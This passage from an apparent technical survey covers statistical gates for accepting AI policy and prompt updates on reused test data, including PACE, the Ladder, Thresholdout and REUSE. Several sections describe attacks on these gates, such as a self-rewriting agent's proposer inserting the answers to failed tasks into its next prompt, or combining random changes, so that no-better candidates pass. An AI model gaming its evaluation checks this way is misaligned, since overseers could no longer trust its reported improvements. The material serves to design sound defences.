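At 1,000 episodes, the sequence with a range of stakes raises the pass mark from 939 to 944. It needs about 1,300 episodes to bring its margin back down to 3.9 points. Its margin keeps growing slowly relative to Hoeffding's as n increases. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because a margin that shrank as fast as Hoeffding's would eventually fail for the reason given above.

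All three rows ignore the scores' actual variance, which makes them too cautious at success rates near 90%. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) gives confidence sequences that use this variance. Like an ordinary normal approximation, they have a width that depends on the variance and are reliable only in large samples.

### Comparing robot policies in fewer trials

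Early stopping is especially useful in robot evaluations, which often have only 10 to 60 trials per policy. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a test for comparing the success rates of two policies. The tester chooses a maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads δ evenly over them. For each possible trial count, it calculates which combinations of successes justify a decision. In simulations, STEP kept its error rate within the stated level, while repeating an ordinary fixed-sample test after each trial exceeded it.

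One experiment compared how well two versions of a policy from the same training run folded a towel. The earlier version succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the later one in 92%. STEP and two other sequential tests needed only 17 to 23 trials per version to detect the improvement. The trials repeated five starting arrangements ten times each, so they provide little evidence about how the policies would handle other arrangements. None of the tests reached a decision when comparing two other policies, which succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 trials at placing a carrot on a plate.

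STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods, partly because it sets a maximum number of trials. Tests that stay valid for any number of trials, such as those based on e-processes, reserve some of their permitted error for trials that will never take place.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use an e-process anyway because it can handle partial credit. Their method, N-SCORE, runs both policies in each round and gives each a score between 0 and 1, which might be the share of subtasks completed. The wealth becomes

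E_n = E_{n−1} · (1 + λ_n · (candidate's score − incumbent's score)),

and the test accepts the candidate when it reaches 1/δ. N-SCORE adjusts λ_n between 0 and 1 to make the wealth grow as fast as possible, judging by earlier rounds.

They replayed recorded trials of five simulated tasks and five tasks on real robots and counted how many trials each test would have needed:

| Method | Simulation, out of 2,000 trials | Real robots, out of 500 trials |
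|---|---|---|
| STEP, pass/fail | 1,280 | 376 |
| N-SCORE, pass/fail | 1,488 | 388 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 598 | 286 |

With partial credit, N-SCORE saved 70% of the trials in simulation and 43% on real robots. With pass/fail scores it saved only about a quarter, so most of the saving in simulation came from the more detailed scores. The percentages also depend on the size of the original experiments, because stopping early saves more trials when the planned experiment was larger than necessary. A policy that earns more partial credit on average may still complete the whole task less often, so developers who judge policies by success rate need pass/fail scores.

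The paper's theorem states that the null hypothesis has a probability of at most α of being true after the test has rejected it, but Ville's inequality only limits the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis if it is true.

### PACE

PACE applies the same kind of bet to agents that rewrite their own prompts. For each candidate, it goes through these steps:

1. Set the wealth to 1.
2. Run the candidate and the incumbent on the same task.
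3. If both succeed or both fail, ignore the task.
4. If only the candidate succeeds, multiply the wealth by 1.5. If only the incumbent succeeds, multiply it by 0.5.
5. Accept the candidate once the wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the tasks run out first.

This is N-SCORE's formula with pass/fail scores and a fixed stake of 0.5, so ties leave the wealth unchanged.

Eight straight wins are enough to pass, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, while seven give only 17.1. A candidate that wins 70% of disagreements increases the logarithm of its wealth by an average of 0.7 · ln(1.5) + 0.3 · ln(0.5) ≈ 0.076 per disagreement, so it needs about 40 disagreements to pass.

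A candidate that wins 60% of disagreements is also a real improvement, but its wealth typically shrinks by about 3% per disagreement. Its expected wealth still rises, but only because of a few very lucky runs. Even with unlimited tasks, its chance of reaching 20 is below 50%. The break-even win rate is 63%, the solution of p · ln(1.5) = (1 − p) · ln(2). With a stake of 0.2, the 60% candidate would pass after about 150 disagreements, but a candidate that won every time would need 17 wins instead of eight.

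ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 language models solving school mathematics problems. The accept rule reused 40 tasks, and a separate set of 120 tasks served as an audit. An accepted change counted as false if it did not improve the audit score. The agents started with a harmful instruction in their prompt, so removing it was a large, known improvement. The table gives averages over five runs:

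| Model | Accept rule | Changes accepted per run | False | Gain in audit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Keep any higher score | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3B | Keep any higher score | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

PACE accepted only the one large improvement and used about 18% fewer evaluations. But a paired test with a fixed sample size did just as well on accuracy and false acceptances, so those benefits came from testing the changes properly rather than from being able to stop early. Five acceptances per model are also too few to establish that the share of false acceptances is low. Zero errors out of five is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share of up to 45%.

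In another experiment, the agents had no planted improvement to find and gave partly random answers. Accepting every change that raised the score led to 13–21 accepted changes per run, of which 72–100% were false. Over three runs per model, PACE accepted one change for each of two models and none for the others. Both acceptances seem to have been false. For a change that affects one task in ten, the audit has a standard error of about 3 percentage points on 120 tasks, so some changes with a small benefit may count as false.

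PACE accepts few changes largely because the task set is small. If each of the 40 tasks counts once, a candidate must at some point lead by at least eight tasks, or 20% of the set, for PACE to accept it. When ZayxShawn planted a less harmful instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average. Accepting any candidate with a higher score gained the full 18, but 17% of the accepted changes were false.

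### Many looks at one candidate, or many candidates

PACE's guarantee allows any number of looks at one candidate, but each new candidate starts with a wealth of 1 and another 5% chance of a false acceptance. ZayxShawn argues against correcting for the number of candidates, partly because that number is unknown in an open-ended run. Using a smaller error level for each new candidate avoids the need to know it, and is easy to combine with a bet. If candidate t were tested at level δ/(t(t+1)), PACE would require 10 straight wins from the first candidate, 19 from the tenth and 31 from the hundredth. ZayxShawn's other objection, that corrections can reject real gains, is stronger. A variant of PACE that controlled the false discovery rate at a level of 0.01 missed the planted improvement entirely.

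Neither version is valid for candidates shaped by earlier results on the same tasks (adaptive dependence). Suppose the incumbent fails eight of the 40 tasks, and the proposer receives those failures and writes the eight answers into the next prompt. If nothing else changes, the candidate wins eight disagreements and loses none. Its wealth reaches 25.6 and PACE accepts it, although it may be no better on any other task. The bet wasn't fair because the candidate's prompt already contained the answers to the tasks it would win, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply.

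Testing each candidate on new tasks makes the bet fair again, and stopping early uses fewer of those tasks. If developers have 1,000 unused episodes in random order and a test ends after 180, they can test the next candidate on the remaining 820, even if the first result helped shape that candidate.

### When the policy changes between looks

Developers sometimes keep a single running count while they update the policy. Suppose every episode is new, and the policy π_i used in episode i may depend on all earlier results but not on episode i itself. Each score then has an expected value of J(π_i), given everything that came before. The argument for the Hoeffding-type sequence still works, but it now gives

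P( for every n, mean score − margin ≤ (J(π_1) + … + J(π_n)) / n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The bound applies to the average success rate of the versions tested, weighted by the number of episodes each one ran, and the latest version can be much worse than that average. Suppose the versions used in the first 900 episodes have a true success rate of 97%, and a faulty update then lowers it to 60% for the last 100. The average is 93.3%, so we would expect about 933 successes and a lower bound of about 89%. That bound is correct for the average, but it is about 29 points above the current policy's true success rate.

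The average can also understate the latest version's performance. If four versions with true rates of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% each run 250 episodes, their average is 87.5%. A lower bound on the average would also hold for the latest version if performance had never fallen during training, but developers are usually trying to find out whether it has.

If the policy changes while an e-process is testing it against a fixed bar, a wealth of 20 is evidence only that at least one of the versions tested was above the bar.

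The average is useful for a claim about a whole period, such as how often a regularly updated service succeeded last month. To make a claim about the latest version, the developers should freeze it, reset the wealth to 1 and count only new episodes. In the example with the faulty update, the last 100 episodes would give about 60 successes and a lower bound of about 42%. If the developers repeat this after every update and want a guarantee for the whole run, they must also give each restart its own share of δ.

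## Bounds that cover every policy the search could reach

Testing every candidate on new episodes keeps a confidence bound valid, but a long run can use up hundreds of thousands of episodes. Developers who want to reuse one evaluation set need a simultaneous bound, which holds for every policy the search could return and therefore for the one it does return. Its margin has to be wider than the margin for a single fixed policy, by an amount that depends on how many policies the search could reach.

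### A finite list of policies

Suppose the developers write down N policies before they see any test data, and the search may return only policies on that list. If each policy gets an error level of δ/N, the union bound gives

P( for every π on the list, J(π) ≥ mean score of π − √( ln(N/δ) / (2n) ) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is the Bonferroni margin with N policies in place of k tests. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin grows from 3.9 percentage points for one policy to 9.2 for a million. N counts every policy on the list, including those that no one tests. In return, the developers can choose from the list however they like, for example by studying the test results task by task.

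This explains why correcting for 1,001 tests did not stop the majority-vote attack. The attacker's final submission could have been any of the 2^1000 possible lists of 1,000 yes/no answers, so N is 2^1000 and the margin is 59 points. The attacker's score of 71% therefore gives a lower bound of 12%, which is correct, because the true accuracy is 50%, but too low to be useful.

### Counting feedback instead of policies

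If the search depends on the test data only through the feedback it receives, it can't reach more policies than there are possible sequences of feedback. This limit holds even though a language model can write far more prompts than anyone could list.

Suppose the proposer learns one bit per round, "accepted" or "rejected", and the developers fix all random seeds beforehand. As with Daedalus2, each answer doubles the number of paths the search can take. After 100 rounds there are 2^100 possible histories, each leading to one particular final policy. Together these policies form a fixed list, even though no one ever writes most of them down, and the test data only determine which one the search returns. With N = 2^100,

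ln(2^100 / 0.05) = 69.3 + 3.0 = 72.3, and √(72.3 / 2,000) = 0.19.

The margin rises from 3.9 to 19 percentage points. It is smaller if acceptances are rare. If the run ends at the fifth acceptance, a history is determined by the rounds in which the acceptances happened, so the number of histories is at most

C(100,0) + C(100,1) + … + C(100,5) = 79,375,496.

The logarithm is then 18.2 + 3.0 = 21.2, and the margin is √(21.2 / 2,000) = 0.10.

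These margins cover every candidate the run tests, as well as the final policy. The candidate in round t depends on the t − 1 earlier answers, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^99 = 2^100 − 1 possible candidates, one fewer than the number of histories. There is also one fewer candidate than histories when the run ends at the fifth acceptance. The developers therefore get a guarantee for the whole run from a single evaluation set.

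*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) states the argument for any kind of test. If a test errs with probability at most β on each fixed candidate, and the earlier feedback can take at most M values, the test errs with probability at most Mβ on a candidate chosen using that feedback. The paper's SparseValidate procedure answers yes/no questions about the held-out data and stops after a set number of "yes" answers, which keeps M small.

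Since the argument isn't limited to Hoeffding's inequality, developers can use the exact binomial test, which makes a large difference here. The table gives the pass mark out of 1,000 for a bar of 90%:

| How the search uses the test data | Possible candidates | Hoeffding | Exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 939 | 916 |
| Chooses from a fixed list of 100 | 100 | 962 | 931 |
| 100 one-bit answers, ends at fifth acceptance | 79 million | none | 953 |
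| 100 one-bit answers, no limit on acceptances | 1.3 × 10^30 | none | 990 |

"None" means that even a perfect score would not be enough. With the exact test, a policy with a true success rate of 97% almost always reaches 953 but almost never reaches 990.

Reusing one test set saves data but may not save computation. Keeping Hoeffding's margin at 3.9 points over 100 rounds of one-bit feedback requires a reused set of about 24,100 episodes, or 7,100 if the run ends at the fifth acceptance. Drawing new episodes for each of 100 tests takes about 254,000 in total. But every candidate has to run on the whole reused set, which makes about 2.4 million runs with 24,100 episodes and 710,000 with 7,100. Reuse therefore makes sense when tasks are hard to collect but take little computation to run.

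More detailed feedback quickly makes the margin too wide to be useful. An exact score on 1,000 episodes can take 1,001 values, or about ten bits. After 100 exact scores, the margin is 59 points. A list of which of the 1,000 tasks a candidate solved can take 2^1000 values, so a single list also widens the margin to 59 points. The count of reachable policies must also include those reachable through informal feedback. If a developer looks up why a candidate failed and tells whoever writes the next one, the search can reach policies that the count left out.

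### The Ladder

The Ladder, the mechanism that Blum and Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, reports scores but releases a new one only after a clear improvement. For scores between 0 and 1 and a step size η, it works as follows:

1. Compute the new submission's score on the held-out data.
2. If it beats the last released score by more than η, release it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
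3. Otherwise, release the old score again.

A participant whose submission does not clearly beat the record learns only that fact. The released score can rise only about 1/η times before it reaches 1, so a history is determined by when the score rose and its new value each time. After t submissions, there are at most (4t/η)^(1/η + 2) possible histories. For a fixed η, this bound grows only as a power of t, whereas the number of possible one-bit histories doubles with every round.

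Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every submission in every history gives the guarantee. For any ε > 0, the probability that the released score differs from the true score of the best submission so far by more than ε + η is at most

exp( −2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · ln(4t/η) + 1 ).

A small step η makes the released scores more precise but allows more histories. With the best η, the error after k submissions is of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if the participants are trying to exploit the feedback. Hardt and Ullman's impossibility result doesn't apply, because the Ladder gives no estimate for submissions that fail to set a record.

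Halving the error takes roughly eight times as much data, compared with four times for a fixed policy. For 100 submissions and δ = 0.05, the best choice of η gives a total error of about 33 percentage points with 1,000 episodes and 7 points with 100,000. Blum and Hardt also prove that no mechanism can bring the error below the order of √(ln k / n), even when the submissions don't depend on the feedback. They leave open whether a better mechanism could get closer to that limit.

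The paper also proposes a practical version that sets its own step. It releases a score when the improvement exceeds the estimated standard error of the difference between the new submission and the record holder. The paper calls this significance test heuristic because submissions may depend on earlier results and the test doesn't correct for repeated testing. This version therefore has no proven error level.

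The Ladder did well in their experiments, though. On 4,000 labels, they adapted the majority-vote attack to the Ladder by voting only among random lists that had set a record. The resulting score was no more inflated than that of the best random list, because each new record makes the next one harder to set, leaving the attacker few lists to combine. When they applied this version of the Ladder to the Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, the ranking barely changed.

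The guarantee assumes a single sequence of records. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyses participants who open several accounts and shows that, for M accounts, the Ladder needs on the order of M/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors, to keep the error within ε. A training run with several branches, each with its own incumbent, would presumably need a similar number of samples if the branches share information.

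### Compressing the feedback and the result

Bertran and colleagues tested whether research agents can work with a one-bit version of the Ladder that reports only whether a model is the best so far. It requires no minimum improvement, but the developers must fix the maximum number of submissions T and of improvements K before the run. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so there are C(T − 1, j − 1) possible histories up to the j-th improvement. Bertran and colleagues give each improvement its own share δ_j of the error level, which leads to a two-sided margin of

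√( ln( 2 · C(T − 1, j − 1) / δ_j ) / (2n) ).

With 5,000 validation examples, T = 50, K = 7 and δ = 0.05 split equally, the margin grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. Choosing T and K after seeing the results would invalidate the bound.

On all eight datasets, agents with one-bit feedback did as well on the held-out data as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better, although there were only three runs per condition. On the five classification datasets, a bound that accounts for the variance of pass/fail scores gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. At the last improvement on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, for example, where accuracy was about 94%, this bound shrank the interval from 4.7 points on each side to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. Some later intervals lay entirely above earlier ones, which certifies that the agents had really improved.

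Bertran and colleagues also applied the counting argument to the result of the search. The short note that they passed to a fresh agent was the only route by which validation data could influence the new model. If the note has at most B tokens from a vocabulary of size V, there are at most V^(B+1) possible notes, and the fresh agent's model has a two-sided margin of

√( ( (B + 1) · ln V + ln(2/δ) ) / (2n) ).

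For 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples, this comes to about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely and most strings are gibberish. They therefore rely mainly on the experiment. With 32-token notes, the fresh agents came within 5% of the original result or beat it for 38 of the 41 improvements. Without a note, they only reached the level of the first attempt, so the notes carried useful information.

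In one language-modelling run, the original agent made about 30 non-default choices. Five fresh agents matched its result using a note of 16 tokens. At eight tokens, the note no longer included details such as the batch size, and performance dropped sharply. The description of a good strategy can evidently be very short if the reader already knows the field.

The certificate applies only to the fresh agent's model and doesn't give a confidence bound for the original model. Both arguments also assume that the agent hadn't seen the validation data during pre-training. Bertran and colleagues argue that it hadn't, because the agents improved gradually and did worse with very short notes, but they accept that only newly collected datasets would settle the question.

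### PAC-Bayes bounds for policies with many parameters

A neural network's parameters vary continuously, so its possible policies don't form a finite list. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the list with a probability distribution Q₀ over policies, the prior, which the developers choose before seeing the test data. Training produces another distribution Q, the posterior. The system draws a policy from Q at random, for example by adding noise to the trained parameters. For any λ > 0 fixed in advance, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

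for every Q, E_Q[J(π)] ≥ E_Q[mean score of π] − ( KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(1/δ) ) / (λn) − λ/8.

E_Q is the average over policies drawn from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖Q₀) = E_Q[ ln( Q(π)/Q₀(π) ) ] measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior Q₀, and is zero if the two are equal. The bound holds even if the prior is a poor guess about which policies are good, but the margin is wider.

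The proof uses the wealth from the Hoeffding-type confidence sequence, now computed for each policy:

W(π) = exp( λn · (mean score − J(π)) − nλ²/8 ).

1. For each fixed policy, the expected value of W(π) over the draw of test episodes is at most 1.
2. The average of W(π) over the prior therefore also has an expected value of at most 1, so it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.
3. A standard inequality says that, for every Q, E_Q[ln W(π)] ≤ KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln E_Q₀[W(π)].
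4. If the average in step 2 is at most 1/δ, inserting the definition of W(π) and rearranging gives the bound.

Only step 2 involves chance, and it doesn't depend on Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over the test episodes, the inequality therefore holds for all posteriors Q at once. Training can use those same episodes to find the Q that maximizes the right-hand side, and the bound remains valid for that Q. This guarantee would no longer hold if training also adjusted the prior or λ to fit the test data.

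The finite list is a special case. If the prior gives each of N policies a probability of 1/N and training settles on one of them, the divergence is ln N. If the prior is a language model that would write note m with probability p(m), and training settles on that note, the divergence is −ln p(m), which can be much smaller than the (B + 1) · ln V in the compression bound. Bertran and colleagues leave open how to build such a prior for agents' notes. They cite Akinwande and colleagues, who obtained informative bounds for image classifiers by using a language model as the prior over prompts.

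For a neural network, a common choice is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for each parameter, centred on the initial parameters θ₀. If the posterior has the same spread around the trained parameters θ, then

KL(Q‖Q₀) = ‖θ − θ₀‖² / (2σ²).

Suppose a network has a million parameters and training moves each by 0.005σ. The divergence is then 12.5, and with 1,000 episodes, δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.32, the margin is about 9 percentage points. If each parameter moves by 0.1σ, the divergence is 5,000 and the bound is too loose to be useful. The number of parameters affects the bound only through the total distance they move. Increasing σ lowers the divergence but adds noise to the policies, which may make them perform worse.

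Such a bound covers the average performance of the noisy policies, so it gives no guarantee to a team that deploys only the central parameters θ. The average score under Q also has to be estimated from a sample of policies, and that estimate needs its own share of δ. Training must score many policies on the same episodes, which requires a repeatable simulator or a way to reweight old data. Developers can reduce the divergence by first using separate episodes to find a good θ₀, but this again means splitting the data.

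### Maximising a bound for one policy

An objective can look much like a PAC-Bayes bound without covering the policy that maximises it. Metelli, Papini and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, derive a lower bound for estimating a new policy's performance from episodes that the current policy collected:

J(π) ≥ reweighted estimate − R · √( (1 − δ) · d₂ / (δn) ).

R is the largest possible size of a return, and d₂ measures how much episodes under the new policy would differ from the recorded ones. It equals 1 if the two policies behave identically and grows as they diverge. The POIS algorithm searches for a policy that maximises an objective built from this bound, then collects a new batch of episodes and repeats.

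For a fixed π, the inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ. But the penalty only allows for the noise in that one policy's estimate, and doesn't grow with the number of policies the search compares. A million policies close to the current one would all have d₂ near 1 and almost the same penalty. Because of the winner's curse, the bound for the policy that maximizes it can fail with probability well above δ.

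The penalty is still useful for training, because it keeps the search away from policies for which the recorded episodes provide little evidence. The bound is also wide, with a margin of at least 14 percentage points when n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and R = 1. That may be enough to offset a moderate selection effect, but it isn't guaranteed to be. To certify the final policy, developers would have to test it on episodes that the last search did not use, or replace the penalty with one that covers the whole search.

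### Thresholdout

Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced alongside SparseValidate, adds noise to the answers to limit how much information the search gets about the held-out data. It builds on differential privacy, which was developed to protect personal data. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any one data point changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. A search that uses only such outputs can't adapt much to the quirks of individual episodes.

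Dwork and colleagues give the algorithm a training set, a held-out set, a threshold such as 0.04 and a budget B. For each policy the search asks about, it does the following:

1. Compute the policy's average score on both sets.
2. Add noise to the threshold and compare it with the difference between the two scores.
3. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, return the training score.
4. If it is above, return the held-out score with some noise added, and reduce the budget by one.
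5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

As long as the scores on the two sets agree, the only information the search gets is that its training score is about right. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with exponential tails.

The theorem covers m questions, each of which may depend on all earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer is within τ of the true performance as long as fewer than B training scores are off by more than τ/2. The required size of the held-out set grows with ln m, so the algorithm can answer very many questions if few of them overfit.

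However, the theorem's constants are very large. With τ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a budget of five, it requires about 6.9 million held-out episodes for 100 questions and about 14 million for a million questions. Dwork and colleagues say the parameter values in their proof are not meant for direct use. By comparison, one-bit feedback that ends at the fifth acceptance gives a Hoeffding margin of about 10 points with 1,000 episodes, although it reveals no scores.

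They therefore used less noise in their experiment. An analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes/no label. The analyst kept the attributes that were correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combined the strongest 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, but its true accuracy was 50%. When the analyst could consult the held-out set only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy was close to the true accuracy. In a second version, 20 of the attributes were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout. However, the theorem gives no guarantee at the settings used in the experiment.

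The budget is also an obstacle for policy training. A search that fits its training tasks closely will often score much higher on them than on held-out tasks, and each question that reveals such a gap uses up one unit. A prompt optimiser that memorises its training tasks could use up a budget of five within its first five candidates.

### Stability in SNPL

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, use the same idea to choose and test policies on one dataset without splitting it. Their method, safe noisy policy learning, starts from a fixed list of policies and an existing baseline. A policy must improve a goal, such as user retention, without violating limits on other outcomes, such as cost. The method has four steps:

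1. For each policy, compute a lower confidence bound on how far it is within each limit, and take the smallest of these bounds.
2. Add noise to this value and keep the policy if the result exceeds a noisy threshold around zero. Stop once a set number of policies, such as ten, have passed.
3. Recompute the bounds for the policies kept, on the same data but without noise, at a stricter error level δ′.
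4. Among those whose bounds are all above zero, return the policy with the largest estimated gain. If there are none, keep the baseline.

Because of the noise, replacing one observation barely changes which policies the second step keeps. Cho and colleagues call a selection ε-stable if it meets the condition for differential privacy. With ε = γ/√n, the stricter level is

δ′ = (δ − β) · exp( −γ²/2 − γ · √( ln(2/β) / 2 ) ),

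where β is a number between 0 and δ that the developers choose to make δ′ as large as possible. For γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, δ′ is about 0.081, so the correction for choosing the policies on the same data is small. Most of the remaining correction is for testing ten policies. With two limits and equal shares of δ′, each bound must allow for about 2.6 standard errors. Correcting for a full list of 2,949 policies would require about 4.1.

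Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on data from a technology company that wanted to send text messages only to the users most likely to respond. There were 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 observations for testing them. They drew samples of different sizes from these observations, repeated each experiment 300 times and set δ = 0.1. With bounds that are valid at any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99% of trials with 12,000 observations, compared with 34% for the best alternative. No policy that SNPL returned broke the limits. With bounds that are valid only in large samples, SNPL's advantage was smaller, and at 4,000 observations a Bonferroni correction for all 2,949 policies gave larger gains than SNPL.

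A synthetic test with larger differences between policies had the opposite result. The first row is for a method that chooses a policy on 25% of the data and tests it on the rest:

| Method | New policy returned, 500 candidates | Average gain | New policy returned, 2,500 candidates | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data splitting | 47% | 0.046 | 51% | 0.051 |
| Bonferroni | 63% | 0.050 | 54% | 0.036 |
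| SNPL | 19% | 0.021 | 20% | 0.024 |

Cho and colleagues explain that they designed SNPL for long lists of policies and effects that are small compared with the noise in the data. The noise that SNPL itself adds may be a better explanation. With their formulas and settings for large-sample bounds, the noise in the second step has a scale of about 27,000/√n, which is roughly 240 for 13,000 observations. The outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the true differences between policies are at most 1. Unless the experiments used less noise than the formulas require, the second step picks policies almost at random. The noise shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows, but its scale would fall to 1 only at about 740 million observations.

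Nearly random selection could explain both results. In the text-message study, the company had already used most of its 1.2 million observations to build the list, so even a random ten probably included good policies, and testing ten is much easier than testing 2,949. In the synthetic test, a random ten would often have missed the best candidates. If the selection was nearly random, developers with a good list could get most of the benefit without a stability correction by drawing ten policies at random before looking at the test data and dividing δ among them.

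## Accepting or rejecting updates on a reused evaluation set

Developers who release a stream of updates must decide whether to accept each one as it arrives, and they rarely have enough new test data for every decision. Three published procedures use one fixed evaluation set for all the decisions. The procedure in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) and REUSE (Sun and colleagues) return only whether an update passed, which makes it possible to correct for every possible history of decisions. TRUST (Gao and colleagues) gives more detailed feedback but requires assuming a limit on how much that feedback inflates later scores.

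### Recycling the error budget

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for feedback on a proposal to let manufacturers update the machine-learning software in medical devices. Any update can make the software worse, but good medical test data are scarce. So Feng and colleagues, several of whom work at the FDA, looked for a valid way to test many updates on data from the same patients.

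With one-bit feedback, 15 tests allow 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 possible updates. A Bonferroni correction over all of them at δ = 0.1 leaves an error probability of about 0.000003 for each update. The correction assigns most of δ to updates that no one will propose.

Recycling the error level of each accepted update avoids some of this waste. If the developers expect every update to pass, they can give the whole error budget of 0.1 to the first test. Each time an update passes, the next test gets the full budget again. After the first rejection, no further update can be accepted. This also works on a reused test set, because only one history consists entirely of acceptances, so the updates in that history form a fixed list.

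A less extreme version reserves part of the budget for tests that follow a rejection. In the simulations by Feng and colleagues, the next test after an accepted update gets 80% of that update's share of the budget. If that test rejects its update, the following test gets 80% of what is left, and so on until the next acceptance. Developers can choose other percentages, but must set each one before seeing the result of the test it applies to.

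### Using the correlation between updates

Successive versions of a model often share most of their training data and make similar mistakes. If one version has just failed, a nearly identical version is unlikely to pass by luck, so the second test can be less strict than a Bonferroni correction requires.

Suppose two successive tests each have a share of 0.01, and the first update fails. The level c for the second test then solves

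P( first test fails and second test passes ) = 0.01,

where the probability assumes that neither update is acceptable. If the two results were independent, c would be 0.0101. If they were perfectly correlated, c would be 0.02, because the second update could pass only when the common p-value lay between 0.01 and 0.02. Real updates fall somewhere in between. The tester can estimate their correlation from the test data, since every update in a run of rejections has actually been scored. Updates that other histories would have produced don't enter the calculation.

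In a more elaborate version, the developers write down an update plan in advance, such as retraining the same model on all the data collected so far. The tester also scores the planned models, but never reveals the results or approves those models for use. The tester uses part of the budget to bound the errors in these scores. A real update that closely resembles a planned one then gets a less strict test, because its errors are already largely accounted for. If the developers depart from the plan, they lose this advantage, but the run-level guarantee still holds.

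Feng and colleagues compared the methods on a model that was refitted as new data arrived. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The test set had 800 observations, the limit was 15 tests, and δ was 0.1. The simulated developer submitted a new version only if that version seemed at least 50% likely to pass.

The equal Bonferroni correction approved two updates on average. Dividing the budget unequally, with recycling, raised this to 4.5, using the correlation within runs of rejections raised it to 5, and the update plan raised it to 5.5. Most of the additional approvals therefore came from dividing the budget better. The final AUC was 0.80 with the plan and 0.75 with the Bonferroni correction. The methods ranked in the same order for a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in intensive care, tested on 500 admissions,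 but the differences were smaller.

Another simulation shows why hiding the scores isn't enough. The starting model was already the best possible one, so every update was a mistake. A developer who learned only "approved" or "not approved" made 50 attempts to overfit a test set of 100 observations. When each test used the full significance level of 0.1, the developer got at least one bad update approved in 75% of runs. The tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures kept the error rate within 10%.

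In these experiments, an update had to beat the original model by a margin that rose by 0.01 with each approval, so an approved update could still be worse than the version it replaced. The same method can instead compare each update with the latest approved version, as REUSE does.

### How REUSE sets the level of each test

REUSE is for loops in which a proposer, typically a language model, creates K candidates per round. The gate compares each one with the incumbent on the same n tasks and returns only its decision. For pass/fail tasks it uses the same coin-toss test as the Statistical Gödel Machine, known as a paired sign test. If the candidate wins W of M disagreements, the p-value is P( Bin(M, 1/2) ≥ W ). In round t, after p earlier acceptances, the error level for each candidate is

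δ_{t,p} = δ · w_t · v_p / ( C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1) ),

with w_t = 1/(t(t+1)) and v_p = 1/((p+1)(p+2)).

The weights w_t and v_p divide the budget over an unlimited number of rounds and acceptances. The rest of the formula corrects for the number of comparisons that could have taken place. Sun and colleagues prove the guarantee as follows:

1. Since the proposer learns only the decisions, each possible history determines one incumbent and K candidates independently of the evaluation set, and the sign test is valid for each of these comparisons.
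2. Before round t, there are C(t−1, p) · K^p histories with p acceptances. The first factor counts the rounds in which the acceptances could have happened, and the second counts which candidate won each time.
3. With K candidates per history, the levels for a given t and p add up to δ · w_t · v_p. Over all t and p, the total is at most δ.

The covered comparisons include all those the run actually makes, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted candidate is better than the version it replaced.

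The levels become extremely small. For t = 100, p = 5, K = 1 and δ = 0.05, C(99, 5) is 71,523,144, and the level is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. By default, REUSE uses half of this for the sign test and half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. If the two versions disagree on 200 of 2,000 tasks, the candidate has to win 156 of them to pass the sign test, a net gain of 5.6 percentage points. A single test at a level of 0.05 would require 113 wins, a net gain of 1.3 points. The sign test's level in REUSE is about 60 trillion times smaller, but the required gain is only about four times as large, because the gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of 1/δ_{t,p}.

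Some growth in the required evidence is unavoidable if it depends only on the numbers of rounds and acceptances. Sun and colleagues show this with an attack that works without access to scores. In each candidate, the proposer combines a small real improvement with a random change that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, with no effect on average. It sizes the real improvement so that the candidate passes only if the random change happens to help on the evaluation set. After many acceptances, it combines the random changes from the accepted candidates into one final candidate, which scores well but is no better than the incumbent. If the threshold rises too slowly with the number of acceptances, the probability that this candidate passes approaches 1. The proof uses graded scores and a slightly different type of test, so it doesn't strictly apply to the sign test in REUSE.

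### The Covertype experiment

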